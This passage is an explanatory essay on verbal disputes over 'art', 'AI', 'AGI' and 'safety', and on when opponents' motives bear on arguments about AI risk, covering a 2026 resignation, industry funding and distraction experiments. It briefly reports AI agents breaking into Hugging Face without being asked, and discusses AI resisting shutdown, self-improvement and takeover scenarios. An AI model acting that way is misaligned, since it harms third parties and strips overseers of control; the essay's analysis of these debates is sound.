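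Chalmers's test is easier to apply to Mara and Tom with a particular picture in mind. A publisher's assistant types a two-line description into Tom's program, looks through forty results and chooses one for the cover of a novel. Mara says the cover isn't really art, and Tom says it is.

They first have to stop using "art", "artist" and "artistic", and probably "creative" as well, and then replace "art" with numbered versions. Mara might define art-1 as something a person makes through skilled, deliberate choices about every part of it. Tom might define art-2 as a picture that moves people. Tom can agree that the cover isn't art-1, because nobody chose each line of it. Mara can agree, perhaps reluctantly, that it is art-2, because some readers will find it moving. They no longer disagree about this part, because it was only a dispute over the word "art".

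The next step is to look for what they still disagree about.

| Question without the word "art" | Do they still disagree? | What would help to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Did a person decide where each line went? | No | They already know |
| Could the cover move a reader? | Probably not | Showing it to readers |
| Should the assistant get the same credit as an illustrator? | Yes | How much the assistant chose and changed, and what credit is for |
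| Should illustrators get paid when a company trains a program on their pictures? | Yes | Copyright law, and evidence about lost work |
| Should the company have asked them first? | Yes | Copyright law, and views about consent |
| Is a novel worse off without a human illustrator? | Perhaps | Possibly nothing beyond what they already know |

The disagreements about credit, pay and consent all remain, but they aren't all part of the original question in Chalmers's sense. Suppose that every illustrator had agreed to the training and received a fair fee. If Mara would then call the cover "art", she had been using the word to complain about consent and pay. If she still wouldn't, she and Tom have two separate disputes, and the one about art had obscured the one about consent. Either way, they can now discuss consent.

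The disagreement in the last row may be mostly about values. If Mara values the fact that somebody drew the picture, she and Tom could agree on all the facts and still disagree about this, though they would at least know what they disagreed about. Tom's remark about photography also becomes more useful once they drop the word. It does little to show who deserves credit for the cover, but what happened to portrait painters after the camera was invented might be relevant to what will happen to illustrators.

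The evidence that Mara and Tom abandoned also matters in court. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026), by the AI researcher Sasha Luccioni and the philosopher Travis LaCroix, explains that when US courts decide whether a company may use a copyrighted work without permission, they consider whether that use threatens the work's market value. Whether image generators have taken work from illustrators could therefore affect whether companies need their permission, and nobody has to decide what art is first. The paper also notes that Anthropic settled a copyright case in 2025 for the largest known sum in history. That case didn't depend on whether a chatbot can write literature.

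Literary prize organizers need a definition of "AI-written," and they should argue over it before anyone enters. Luccioni and LaCroix report that authors have lost literary prizes and book deals because people suspected them of using AI. If a rule bans "AI-written" books without defining the term, judges have to guess whether it covers an author who asked a chatbot for a synonym.

### What "AI" refers to

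Luccioni and LaCroix argue that the word "AI" causes much of the confusion. They describe protest posters showing killer robots, surveillance cameras and figures for chatbots' water use. In Montréal, vandals wrote "BURN THE DATA CENTERS" on the walls of Mila, an AI research institute. It is unclear what single thing all these people oppose.

They distinguish three ways the word "AI" is indeterminate. The first is referential, because people don't consistently use the word for one class of things. They may mean a technique, a chatbot, an industry's buildings or a machine that doesn't exist yet, and may switch between these without noticing. The second is conceptual, because experts don't agree on what counts as AI. Definitions based on learning, reasoning or autonomy each draw the boundary in a different place. The third is ontological, because the things people call AI may have no common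 nature. In that case, history, institutions and marketing hold the category together.

None of these kinds of indeterminacy implies the others, and each needs a different response. Two gardeners can easily mean the same dandelion even though weeds have no common nature, and two people who name a particular hiring program know what they are talking about even if nobody can define AI. Naming the system deals with the first kind. A lawmaker can deal with the second by choosing a definition for one purpose. The third is a reason not to assume that what is true of one system is true of the rest.

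People who forget this can easily equivocate, using one word in two senses so that an argument seems to prove more than it does. Luccioni and LaCroix cite Jensen Huang, who said in a 2026 interview that the world would use much more fossil fuel within four or five years, but also "if you want a future that's sustainable, lean into AI". They object that the AI most useful for modeling the climate or finding new materials is mainly small predictive programs, while the huge demand for power comes from large language models. The benefits of the small programs don't justify the language models' power use. The two kinds aren't fully separate, since a language model can help a scientist write the small program. But Huang's conclusion needs evidence about that help, and calling both kinds "AI" makes the evidence seem unnecessary.

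Critics of AI can equivocate too. Bias in a hiring program is good evidence against that program and others like it, but it is little evidence of whether a chatbot gives sound medical advice.

"AI" also carries praise, much like the words Stevenson discussed. According to Luccioni and LaCroix, researchers coined "artificial intelligence" in the 1950s partly to attract funding for a summer workshop, and the name still makes a product sound advanced and independent. Protesters who write "Fuck AI" on a window try to attach blame to the word instead, but leave its meaning as vague as before.

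### Does protest against "AI" help the companies?

Luccioni and LaCroix argue that this kind of protest backfires. When people treat AI as a single thing with a will of its own, they repeat the picture companies use to sell it. This makes the products seem more powerful and so more valuable, and draws attention away from the people who decide what to build. They add that executives' warnings of catastrophe serve as marketing too.

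Luccioni and LaCroix illustrate the last part of the argument with an incident from July 2026, when AI agents developed by OpenAI went onto the internet to examine datasets on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. They complain that talk of "rogue" agents turned a company's security failure into a quirk of the technology. The warning is fair, but both descriptions can be true. A dog can bite someone on its own initiative, and its owner may still have to pay. Dropping the word "rogue" leaves the useful questions of what the agents did, what OpenAI could have foreseen and who was responsible for stopping them.

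Luccioni and LaCroix make a causal claim when they argue that protest helps companies, but they don't test it. In a simple test, researchers could show some people a protest against "AI" and others a protest against a named company's data center, then ask both groups how powerful they think the technology is and whom they hold responsible for its effects. If the argument is right, the first group should be more impressed by the technology and less inclined to blame the company.

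Some of the paper's own evidence points the other way. San Francisco, New York State and Thailand, among other places, have temporarily halted data center construction after local opposition, presumably against the companies' wishes. A more modest version of the argument fits these cases better. The campaigns that stopped construction had a specific target and a demand that officials could grant, both of which a slogan against AI lacks.

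Luccioni and LaCroix also claim, too strongly, that policies to govern "AI" will necessarily fail if the word doesn't refer to a unified class of technologies. "Medicine" covers both aspirin and vaccines, and regulators manage to govern both. Luccioni and LaCroix themselves report that an EU law with a broad definition of AI has required companies to mark AI-generated content since August 2026, and that this led OpenAI and Anthropic to adopt watermarks.

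Their examples do show that careless definitions can cause problems. South Korea and Kazakhstan define AI by its ability to imitate human thinking, while the EU and the United States emphasize its autonomy, so a program could be AI in one country and ordinary software in another. A proposed Canadian law, which never passed, would have governed "high-impact systems" but left that term to be defined in later regulations, and critics gave this as one reason to oppose it.

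The word "AI" is vague, but that doesn't show whether fears about AI are exaggerated. Luccioni and LaCroix describe those fears as a "moral panic", which they define as outrage far greater than the actual harm. They also call the underlying anxieties genuine and justified. Calling a fear a panic lowers people's opinion of it before anyone has compared the outrage with the harm. Even if everyone stopped using the word "AI", they could still disagree about whether the systems that laboratories are building could one day resist being shut down. Bristow and colleagues found that much of the divide between the ethics and safety camps stems from this question.

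### "AGI", "superintelligence", "safety" and "harm"

"AGI", short for artificial general intelligence, usually means a system about as capable as a person across most intellectual tasks. "Superintelligence" means one that far exceeds people. Luccioni and LaCroix regard both as speculative constructs that don't exist and may never. Whether they are right depends heavily on how capable a system must be to count as either one.

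Suppose Tom says that AGI will arrive within three years and Mara says that it never will. Tom might mean a program that can do most office work for less than a person's salary, while Mara might mean a machine that understands what it is doing, so both could be right. If they drop the term, they can forecast how much office work programs will be able to do by a given date, then check the forecast when that date comes. Whether a machine can understand anything is a separate question, and may be one of Chalmers's bedrock disputes.

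Someone who doesn't separate the two senses of AGI can draw bad conclusions. A doubter might think that office jobs are safe because machines don't understand anything and AGI is therefore far away, but a program might not need understanding to replace a clerk. An enthusiast might hear that AGI in Tom's sense is close and conclude that machines will soon outthink people at everything.

"Safety" is more like one of Gallie's contested concepts. To call something safe is to praise it, and safety has several parts that people rank differently. Both camps could also cite aircraft engineering as a model, one for how engineers prevent rare disasters and the other for how investigators hold manufacturers to account after ordinary failures. Neither camp is therefore likely to persuade the other to give up the word. In conversation, they can say "preventing loss of control" or "preventing biased decisions"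 instead. The word is harder to avoid when a government sets up a safety institute, because the definition of safety will then determine which work gets funded.

Some speakers use "harm" only for injuries that have already happened, and others include the chance of future ones. If the first group says that the real harms of AI are happening now, and the second says that the worst harms are still to come, the two claims may be compatible. But the groups probably do disagree about how to divide money and attention between present injuries and future risks, and they would still disagree about that if they stopped using the word "harm".

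The word "harm" also suggests a wrong. If publishers had replaced Mara with a cheaper illustrator, few people would say the illustrator had harmed her, though she would have lost just as much. When Mara calls her lost commissions a harm of AI, Tom may hear an accusation and deny the harm when he only means to deny the wrongdoing. They could agree that she lost work and then discuss whether the way she lost it was unfair, which would bring them back to the questions of consent and pay.

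### Banning superintelligence

In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. A November 2026 article in Reason magazine, *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, objects that the bill's terms cover existing systems.

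People need to have this dispute over definitions, because a company could break the law by building something that fits the bill's definition. The two sides can simply check whether a model already on sale has the listed traits. If it does, the bill would ban that model, whatever the bill's title suggests.

A supporter could answer that the list is meant to stop dangerous systems before they become superintelligent, so it may be right to include some that already exist. The disagreement would then be about whether to ban those systems, and neither side could settle it by defining "superintelligence". But voters might need to know that the list includes existing systems, because someone who favors banning superintelligence may be picturing a future machine that runs the world, and might feel differently about a program they use at work.

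In November, Casar named a narrower ban as a priority for the next Congress. It would cover recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. The test would then be how people build a system, which may be easier to check than how capable it is. The ban would still need a definition, because legislators would have to say whether it covers engineers who ask a model to write some of the code for its successor and then review every line themselves.

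### A yardstick for capability

OpenAI and Anthropic have recently argued differently about a similar limit. On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI laboratories agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Altman and Brockman suggested measuring ability by perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

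Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, at each step, assigns a probability to every word that might come next. If it gives the actual next word a probability of one in four on average, its perplexity is 4. (The average is geometric, so probabilities of one in two and one in eight also give 4.) A better predictor has a lower perplexity, and a perfect one would score 1.

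Four days later, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures on the measure and offered to collaborate, but he objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that laboratories could easily game it, and that a limit based on it would push them toward more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. The last objection makes sense if reinforcement learning can make a model better at solving problems without making it much better at predicting text. A laboratory at the limit could then keep making its models more capable without passing it.

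OpenAI had said what it wanted the measure for, which is the main reason this exchange didn't turn into an argument about what intelligence really is. Chalmers likewise recommends that people decide what job they want X to do and look for something that can do it, instead of asking what X is. The job here was to determine when laboratories should stop and show their safeguards. Kaplan could accept that purpose and argue that perplexity would serve it badly, without needing a rival definition of superintelligence.

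It also helped that both companies could calculate the number. OpenAI could check or reinterpret Kaplan's figures, and research could support or undermine his objections. For example, someone could test whether models with the same perplexity differ widely in their ability to write software or find security flaws. If they do, OpenAI would have a reason to change or supplement the measure.

The exchange is only days old, and OpenAI and Anthropic have not agreed on a measure. They also had an easier task than Congress, because both already wanted some way of pacing development and neither was writing a criminal law. Someone who opposes any limit would have less reason to help improve the measure. The two companies are rivals, and a limit might hurt one more than the other. But anyone with access to the models can recalculate the models' perplexity without knowing why either company published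 its views.

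## When does an opponent's motive bear on the argument?

Mara can't check most of what Tom tells her, whereas OpenAI can check Anthropic's perplexity figures. If Tom says that publishers are cutting their art budgets, and that he heard it from clients he won't name, she has only his word for it. His job selling an image generator is a good reason to ask for more evidence. But Mara brought up his motive after he had argued that a picture that moves someone is art, and she could have judged that argument without knowing where he worked.

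### Arguments and testimony

An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises. Suppose Tom argues that every publisher with an image generator still hires illustrators, and that Mara's publisher has a generator, so it still hires illustrators. The first premise is doubtful, and it wouldn't become true if Tom worked for free. But the conclusion does follow from the two premises, and it would still follow if Mara's best friend had made the argument, so Tom's salary can't make it invalid.

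In the 1940s the writer C. S. Lewis coined the term "Bulverism" for the habit of assuming that someone is wrong and then explaining how they came to be so silly. He named it after Ezekiel Bulver, an imaginary boy who heard his mother dismiss his father's argument about triangles as something he said only because he was a man. Lewis thought that critics should show that a belief is false before explaining why someone holds it. In his example, a man does his accounts and concludes that he has a large bank balance. A friend who suspects wishful thinking can find out only by checking the sum, not by studying the man's psychology.

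Rejecting an argument solely because of an opponent's motive is one form of what philosophers call the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim by its origin. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene while dozing in front of a fire and picturing a snake with its tail in its mouth. Benzene is a ring, even though dreaming is an unreliable way to work out a molecule's structure.

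Lewis's friend can check the sum, but people often have to rely on testimony that they can't check. The argumentation theorist Douglas Walton discussed a case in which Wilma says that reports about acid rain are exaggerated, and Bob points out that she is president of a coal company. Bob has given listeners a reason not to treat Wilma as a neutral guide, which matters if they were about to take her word for it, but he hasn't shown that the reports are accurate. Walton therefore held that a circumstantial ad hominem, which objects to the speaker's interests or situation instead of the argument, is sometimes reasonable. He separated charges of bias, like Bob's, from charges of inconsistency, as when a child tells a parent who smokes that they have no business warning against cigarettes. The child may be right that the parent is inconsistent, but the parent's warning is still correct.

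A speaker's motive can weaken their testimony, but discrediting a witness normally gives the listener no reason to believe the opposite. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a new AI model is dangerous, and an engineer says that it is. If the engineer would say so in 80% of the cases where it was true and 10% of the cases where it was false, the listener's estimate should rise to about 47%. An engineer who profits from alarm might say so in 80% of the true cases and 60% of the false ones, and the estimate should then rise only to about 13%. If the engineer would say so whether or not it was true, the estimate should stay at 10%. It should fall below 10% only if the engineer were more likely to raise the alarm about safe models than about dangerous ones.

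Raising a motive is fair under these conditions:

- The listener is relying on the speaker's word for something that they can't check.
- The speaker's interest favors what they said over the alternatives.
- The critic has some evidence of that interest besides the fact that the speaker disagrees.
- The critic would raise the same point about someone on their own side.
- The critic concludes that the claim needs better support, not that it is false.

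The second condition is the hardest to apply to warnings about AI. Lawyers tend to give more weight to a statement that damages the person who makes it. An AI company's warning that its product could kill everyone looks like such a statement, but many critics think it is an advertisement. This disagreement became front-page news in September 2026.

### A resignation and a call to slow down

On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced his resignation from Anthropic on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) quotes his charge that both companies are "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" and reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Coxon expected people to dismiss the warning as publicity.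 In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". If anything, he added, many executives choose their words to sound sensible in the press, but he had heard the same people express fear.

Outsiders can't check what Coxon heard his colleagues say, so his own interests matter. He probably gave up a great deal of money by leaving, which is some evidence that he meant it. He also had support from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. The Straits Times'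 *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) noted that Anthropic had removed a pledge to stop developing its models if it failed to control their risks.

A few days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down for two reasons. AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, which had sped up progress since about the summer, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside each leading company with employee-level access, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first of these steps. Amodei remarked that people had accused Anthropic of hype, "doomerism" and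 regulatory capture because of its earlier warnings. His call to slow down soon led to the same accusations.

### Marketing and capture

Richard Seymour, a British socialist author, described warnings of AI doom as marketing in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He used the term "criti-hype", which the technology scholar Lee Vinsel coined for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. In Seymour's view, insiders who say that their product could end the human race are also saying that their work is supremely important and deserves enormous investment. The science writer Philip Ball called extinction a story imposed by the industry in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*. Luccioni and LaCroix had also described executives' warnings as marketing.

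Besides questioning motives, Seymour argued that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat does, and that theories of AI takeover shift from using "goal" as a convenient description of behavior to treating it as a real cause inside the machine. This is an objection to the argument itself, and Lewis would have approved of his putting it first. But it may not be enough, because a system can do damage by steering persistently toward some outcome whether or not it has an inner life, and OpenAI's agents did break into Hugging Face. Seymour would need to show that systems without real goals can't behave like that on a larger scale.

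Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets rules that serve it at the public's expense, for example by being too costly for smaller rivals to follow. On September 15 the conservative site Legal Insurrection published *Mollie Hemingway* (LaChance, 2026), which quoted Hemingway, who edits the conservative magazine The Federalist. She said that those calling for regulation wanted "control for a post-Trump environment" and to keep everyone else out for decades. The next day the left-leaning New Republic ran *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (2026), in which Timothy Noah called President Trump a fool for saying that no regulation was needed but warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Hemingway and Noah both suspected the same companies of seeking regulatory capture, yet she opposed new rules and he wanted better ones, so a legislator can't decide how to vote from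 that suspicion alone.

Matthew Petti argued in the libertarian magazine *Reason* that fear of superintelligence is leading to decisions that make AI less transparent and concentrate the industry in fewer hands (*The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe*, 2026). This is a claim about effects, so people could investigate it without asking what campaigners secretly wanted. Sincere campaigners could still be doing the damage, and who funds them doesn't affect whether Petti is right.

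### Two counterattacks

A day after publishing Seymour's article, Jacobin ran the first reply, Leigh Phillips's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026). Phillips conceded that Silicon Valley had produced expensive hype before and that earlier predictions of doom had failed, but he pointed out that there is a wolf in the story of the boy who cried wolf. He also quoted a post from the previous week in which Seymour had called AI risk "100 percent bullshit" and a "PR game" that technology executives had played for more than a decade. Seymour was more careful in his article, where he wrote that he didn't doubt the good faith of Coxon and Hubinger. The post implies that people who warn about AI risk are pretending, while the article's argument requires only that their words serve the industry, which could be true even if they are sincere.

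On September 25 Tyler Johnston concluded that the accusation of running a paid influence campaign "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets" (Johnston, 2026, *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*). Johnston founded the Midas Project, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter oversight of AI companies. He used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts from dozens of X accounts attacking people who warn about AI. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" and linking AI safety to the "woke left". All nine spiked right after Coxon's resignation. Many of the posts came from people tied to the White House, to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or to political groups such as Leading the Future, which has industry backing.

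The posts do show that people with a stake in avoiding regulation spread the attacks. They are weaker evidence of coordination, because a widely reported resignation would produce a burst of posts from critics even if they had never spoken to each other. Johnston searched for accounts promoting the backlash and didn't compare them with accounts on the other side. He also found active critics with no known industry ties, including some on the left, and acknowledged that many well-funded groups are spreading warnings about AI as well. Even if he is right about both sides, a reader who distrusted the warnings now has a reason to distrust the attacks on them, and still doesn't know how dangerous AI is.

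Scott Alexander replied three weeks later in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026). He is a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, and he helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI may escape human control. He treated the charges of marketing, distraction and regulatory capture as versions of one story in which companies invent the danger for profit, and called them all clearly false. He argued that experts outside the big companies are just as worried as those inside, that the executives gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that such a plot would be incredibly stupid. Readers can check the first two claims, which makes this exchange more useful than most quarrels about motives.

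### Are researchers outside the companies less worried?

If companies had invented the danger to sell products, researchers who don't profit from those products should mostly be unconcerned. Alexander cites a 2024 survey in which Grace and colleagues questioned 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences. Most were academics with no company affiliation. Over half of all respondents saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity, and 72% thought that AI safety research should have a higher priority.

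*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025) reports an earlier survey by the same team, from 2023. Of 2,778 researchers, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the question's wording. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced systems.

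These numbers are hard to reconcile with the idea that only people who profit from the fear express it. But they don't fully support Alexander's claim that outsiders are "just as concerned", because he gives only a total for a mostly academic group, not separate figures for researchers inside and outside the companies. Academics also have interests. Some hope to work for an AI company, and Gebru and colleagues called academics largely dependent on Silicon Valley's money. But wanting a job at OpenAI doesn't obviously favor talk of extinction, since predicting that AI will cure cancer could please the company just as well.

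It is also fair to ask about the people who ran the survey. The research group AI Impacts has received money from donors who worry about existential risk, and worried researchers may have been more willing to answer. The proper response is to examine the questions and the sampling, which the group discusses in its methods *FAQ*. The survey also shows only what researchers believe will happen, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* cautions that their expertise is in AI research rather than forecasting.

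Alexander also points to individuals, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Yann LeCun for work on deep learning and began warning the public in 2023. Alexander writes that neither was affiliated with a major AI company, which is misleading in Hinton's case because he had only just left Google. LeCun, who isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Alexander's co-authors on *AI 2027*, left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Risking that much money is strong evidence of sincerity but weaker evidence of being right, since people have made great sacrifices for mistaken beliefs.

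### Which came first, the warnings or the companies?

Alexander's second argument depends on dates. He links to a 62-page record of an October 27, 2013 discussion about AI safety strategy between Amodei, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. Amodei had no job in the technology industry then, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In a 2017 podcast, when he was an ordinary employee of OpenAI, Amodei worried that companies would race each other and neglect safety, and hoped that they would cooperate instead. That year he hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested that OpenAI build a coalition of laboratories to avoid a catastrophic race. Hedley later told the New Yorker that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win.

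In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that he joined the field in 2014 hoping to speed up medical research, soon came to see that AI would also bring serious risks, and began working on them in 2016. The 2013 record suggests that he was thinking about them even earlier. It is also better evidence than anything he writes now, because he had not yet founded a company whose reputation he might want to protect. Sam Altman likewise called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival in a February 2015 blog post, ten months before OpenAI was announced.

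Seymour notes in Jacobin that fear of AI was part of the justification for founding OpenAI in 2015. Neither Amodei nor Altman had a chatbot then, so they can't have made up the danger to sell one. A frightening story may still have helped OpenAI attract its first donors, or companies may now repeat an old and sincere fear because it is good for business.

Testing that last possibility would require finding out whether the warnings bring in money. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions the usual assumption that they do. Investment and talk of extinction both surged after ChatGPT came out, but a simpler explanation is that the chatbot attracted the investors, and the rapid development they paid for then alarmed people. Researchers could help settle the question by showing managers the same product with and without a warning from its maker about extinction,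 then asking what they would pay for it.

### Money on both sides

Political money from the AI industry has gone to both supporters and opponents of regulation, although critics who allege regulatory capture treat the industry as a single actor that wants it. Leading the Future, which campaigns against strict AI rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers that included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic said it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI regulation. These were early sums and don't show what each side went on to spend. But they do show Brockman funding opposition to the kind of rules that critics say would entrench OpenAI. Either he misjudged his company's interests, or those rules would have helped OpenAI less than critics think.

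Anthropic could benefit from rules that would hurt its rivals. To check whether a particular proposal would have this effect, a critic would need to work out what each company would have to spend or change to comply. If Anthropic already does everything the proposal requires and its smaller competitors can't afford to, the charge of regulatory capture looks strong. If the proposal applies only to companies that spend billions on training, start-ups have little to fear from it.

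Voters can also use political donations to judge how independent a messenger is, which is useful when they can't evaluate the message. A person who sees an advertisement against an AI bill may reasonably want to know that an AI investor paid for it. But the donations can't show whether AI is dangerous, just as spending on climate policy by oil companies and environmental groups can't show how warm the oceans are.

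### Being sincere with something to gain

Dave Karpf, who teaches media and politics at George Washington University, grants in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei has a conscience and believes what he writes, but thinks people should be wary of him anyway. Karpf points out that Anthropic was leading the race, was preparing to sell shares to the public, and hadn't delayed the sale. He thinks that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, and that Amodei will revise them if they get in the company's way.

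Sincerity and self-interest can easily coexist, partly because sincere fears about AI can lead people to start AI companies. Someone who believes that AI will be immensely powerful, that it could be disastrous, and that careful people should therefore build it first has a reason to found a laboratory. If the laboratory succeeds, the founder becomes rich and has a large stake in the belief that careful people should be in charge, without ever having lied. Seymour describes the same reasoning when he asks why people would build a technology they fear, and answers that they justify it by the risk itself.

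A conflict of interest arises from someone's position and doesn't require bad intent. A judge whose sister is suing a company shouldn't hear the case, even if everyone agrees that the judge is honest, because honest people also find it easier to believe what suits them. A surgeon may sincerely recommend an operation and also earn more by performing it, so a sensible patient gets a second opinion without accusing the surgeon of dishonesty. Alexander's evidence counts heavily against the theory that Amodei is pretending, but it has little bearing on whether Amodei should help choose the people who inspect his company.

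Self-interest can also affect the remedy someone proposes more than their diagnosis of the problem. Amodei worried about a race between companies years before he ran a company, so that job didn't produce the worry. But he could have proposed a ban, a tax, strict liability for damage or a state-run laboratory. He instead proposed a coordinated slowdown that would let companies work on safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This may be the best response available, but a company in the lead could also comfortably accept it.

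Karpf's objection to the embedded evaluators shows how to address a conflict of interest without guessing at anyone's motives. He asks who would pay the evaluators and how much. He argues that evaluators who earned a fifth of what the company's employees earned would eventually apply for the employees' jobs, and that evaluators whose pay was raised to match by the company's funders would hardly be independent. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that banks accept supervisors because governments force them to. He thinks voluntary inspection would look more like Enron's arrangement with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed. Karpf somewhat overstates Amodei's faith in self-regulation, since Amodei also wants governments to make other companies accept evaluators. Still, the question about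 pay is a good one whatever Amodei's motives are.

Karpf's prediction that Amodei will drop his proposals when they become inconvenient can also be tested. In his November essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. This is a real but modest sacrifice for a company in a race. A longer delay that allowed a rival to overtake Anthropic would be a much better test.

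### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

The third charge is that talk of extinction draws attention away from the damage AI is already doing. This was one of the main points of contention in the 2023 dispute over the pause letter. That June, a *Nature* editorial quoted in *Big bang, low bar* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The charge returned in September 2026, when Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* described the threat of an AI apocalypse as a way to misdirect opposition and regulation.

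"Misdirect" implies intent, but an honest warning could also crowd out other concerns, and a cynical one could fail to. The effect is easier to study than the intention. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, looked for a distraction effect in three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, none of whom took part in more than one. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 participants in the United States. The second, in May, had 1,500 there and 1,500 in the United Kingdom, and the third, in June, had 4,800 in the United States.

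Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and a third read about AI's benefits. The control group saw no headlines. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times. If extinction stories distract people from immediate harms, those who read them should have rated those harms as less serious than the control group did.

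In the first experiment, participants rated on a five-point scale how capable AI was of causing various harms. Hoes and Gilardi then realized that "capable" could mean either that a harm was likely or that it would be severe. In the second experiment, they asked separately about likelihood over the next ten years and about impact, on ten-point scales. In the third, they asked about capability, likelihood, and impact. The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed people's ratings of immediate harms. A negative number would suggest that the headlines distracted people from those harms.

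| Rating of immediate harms | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happened (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and that many tests will produce some striking results by chance, so they adjusted their calculations to demand stronger evidence. After this adjustment, only the increase of 0.18 in the first experiment was statistically significant. It is evidence against distraction, because people who had read about extinction also thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms. As expected, the headlines raised the rating of AI's capability to cause existential harms, by 0.28 points on the five-point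 scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third.

The drop of 0.42 in the second experiment deserves more attention than the paper's title suggests. Critics of extinction talk would predict such a drop, and it narrowly missed the usual significance threshold of 0.05, with an adjusted p-value of 0.051. But it didn't reappear in the larger third experiment. The figures there imply that the true effect on perceived impact was probably between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4, so a fall as big as the earlier one looks unlikely. It may matter that each person rated a single statement of each kind in the second experiment but rated all of them in the third.

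People in every group also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones and thought AI more capable of causing them, but they rated the potential impact of the two about equally. Hoes concludes in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussing long-term risks doesn't automatically make people less alert to present problems. That seems right for ordinary readers, at least in the minutes after they read five headlines. Years of such headlines might affect them differently, and so might the 2026 news that AI agents had broken into other companies' systems.

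The experiments provide little evidence about institutions, where the charge is most plausible. A participant could give every harm a high rating, but a legislative committee with time for only one AI bill has to choose, and so does a foundation with a fixed budget or a newspaper with one reporter on the subject. If an editor runs a story about extinction instead of one about a biased hiring program, readers may keep the concerns they already had, but they don't learn about the hiring program. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, counts the experiments as evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but says they leave open the effects on agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

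There is limited, mixed evidence on whether talk of extinction draws institutions' attention and money away from present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI came out in October 2023, after months of publicity about extinction, and it dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as more exotic dangers. A few days later, three of the four roundtables on risk at the British government's AI Safety Summit covered subjects related to existential risk. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded, $1.1 million over two years, having given it $1 million over three years in 2021. None of this shows how much attention or money present harms would have received if nobody had mentioned extinction.

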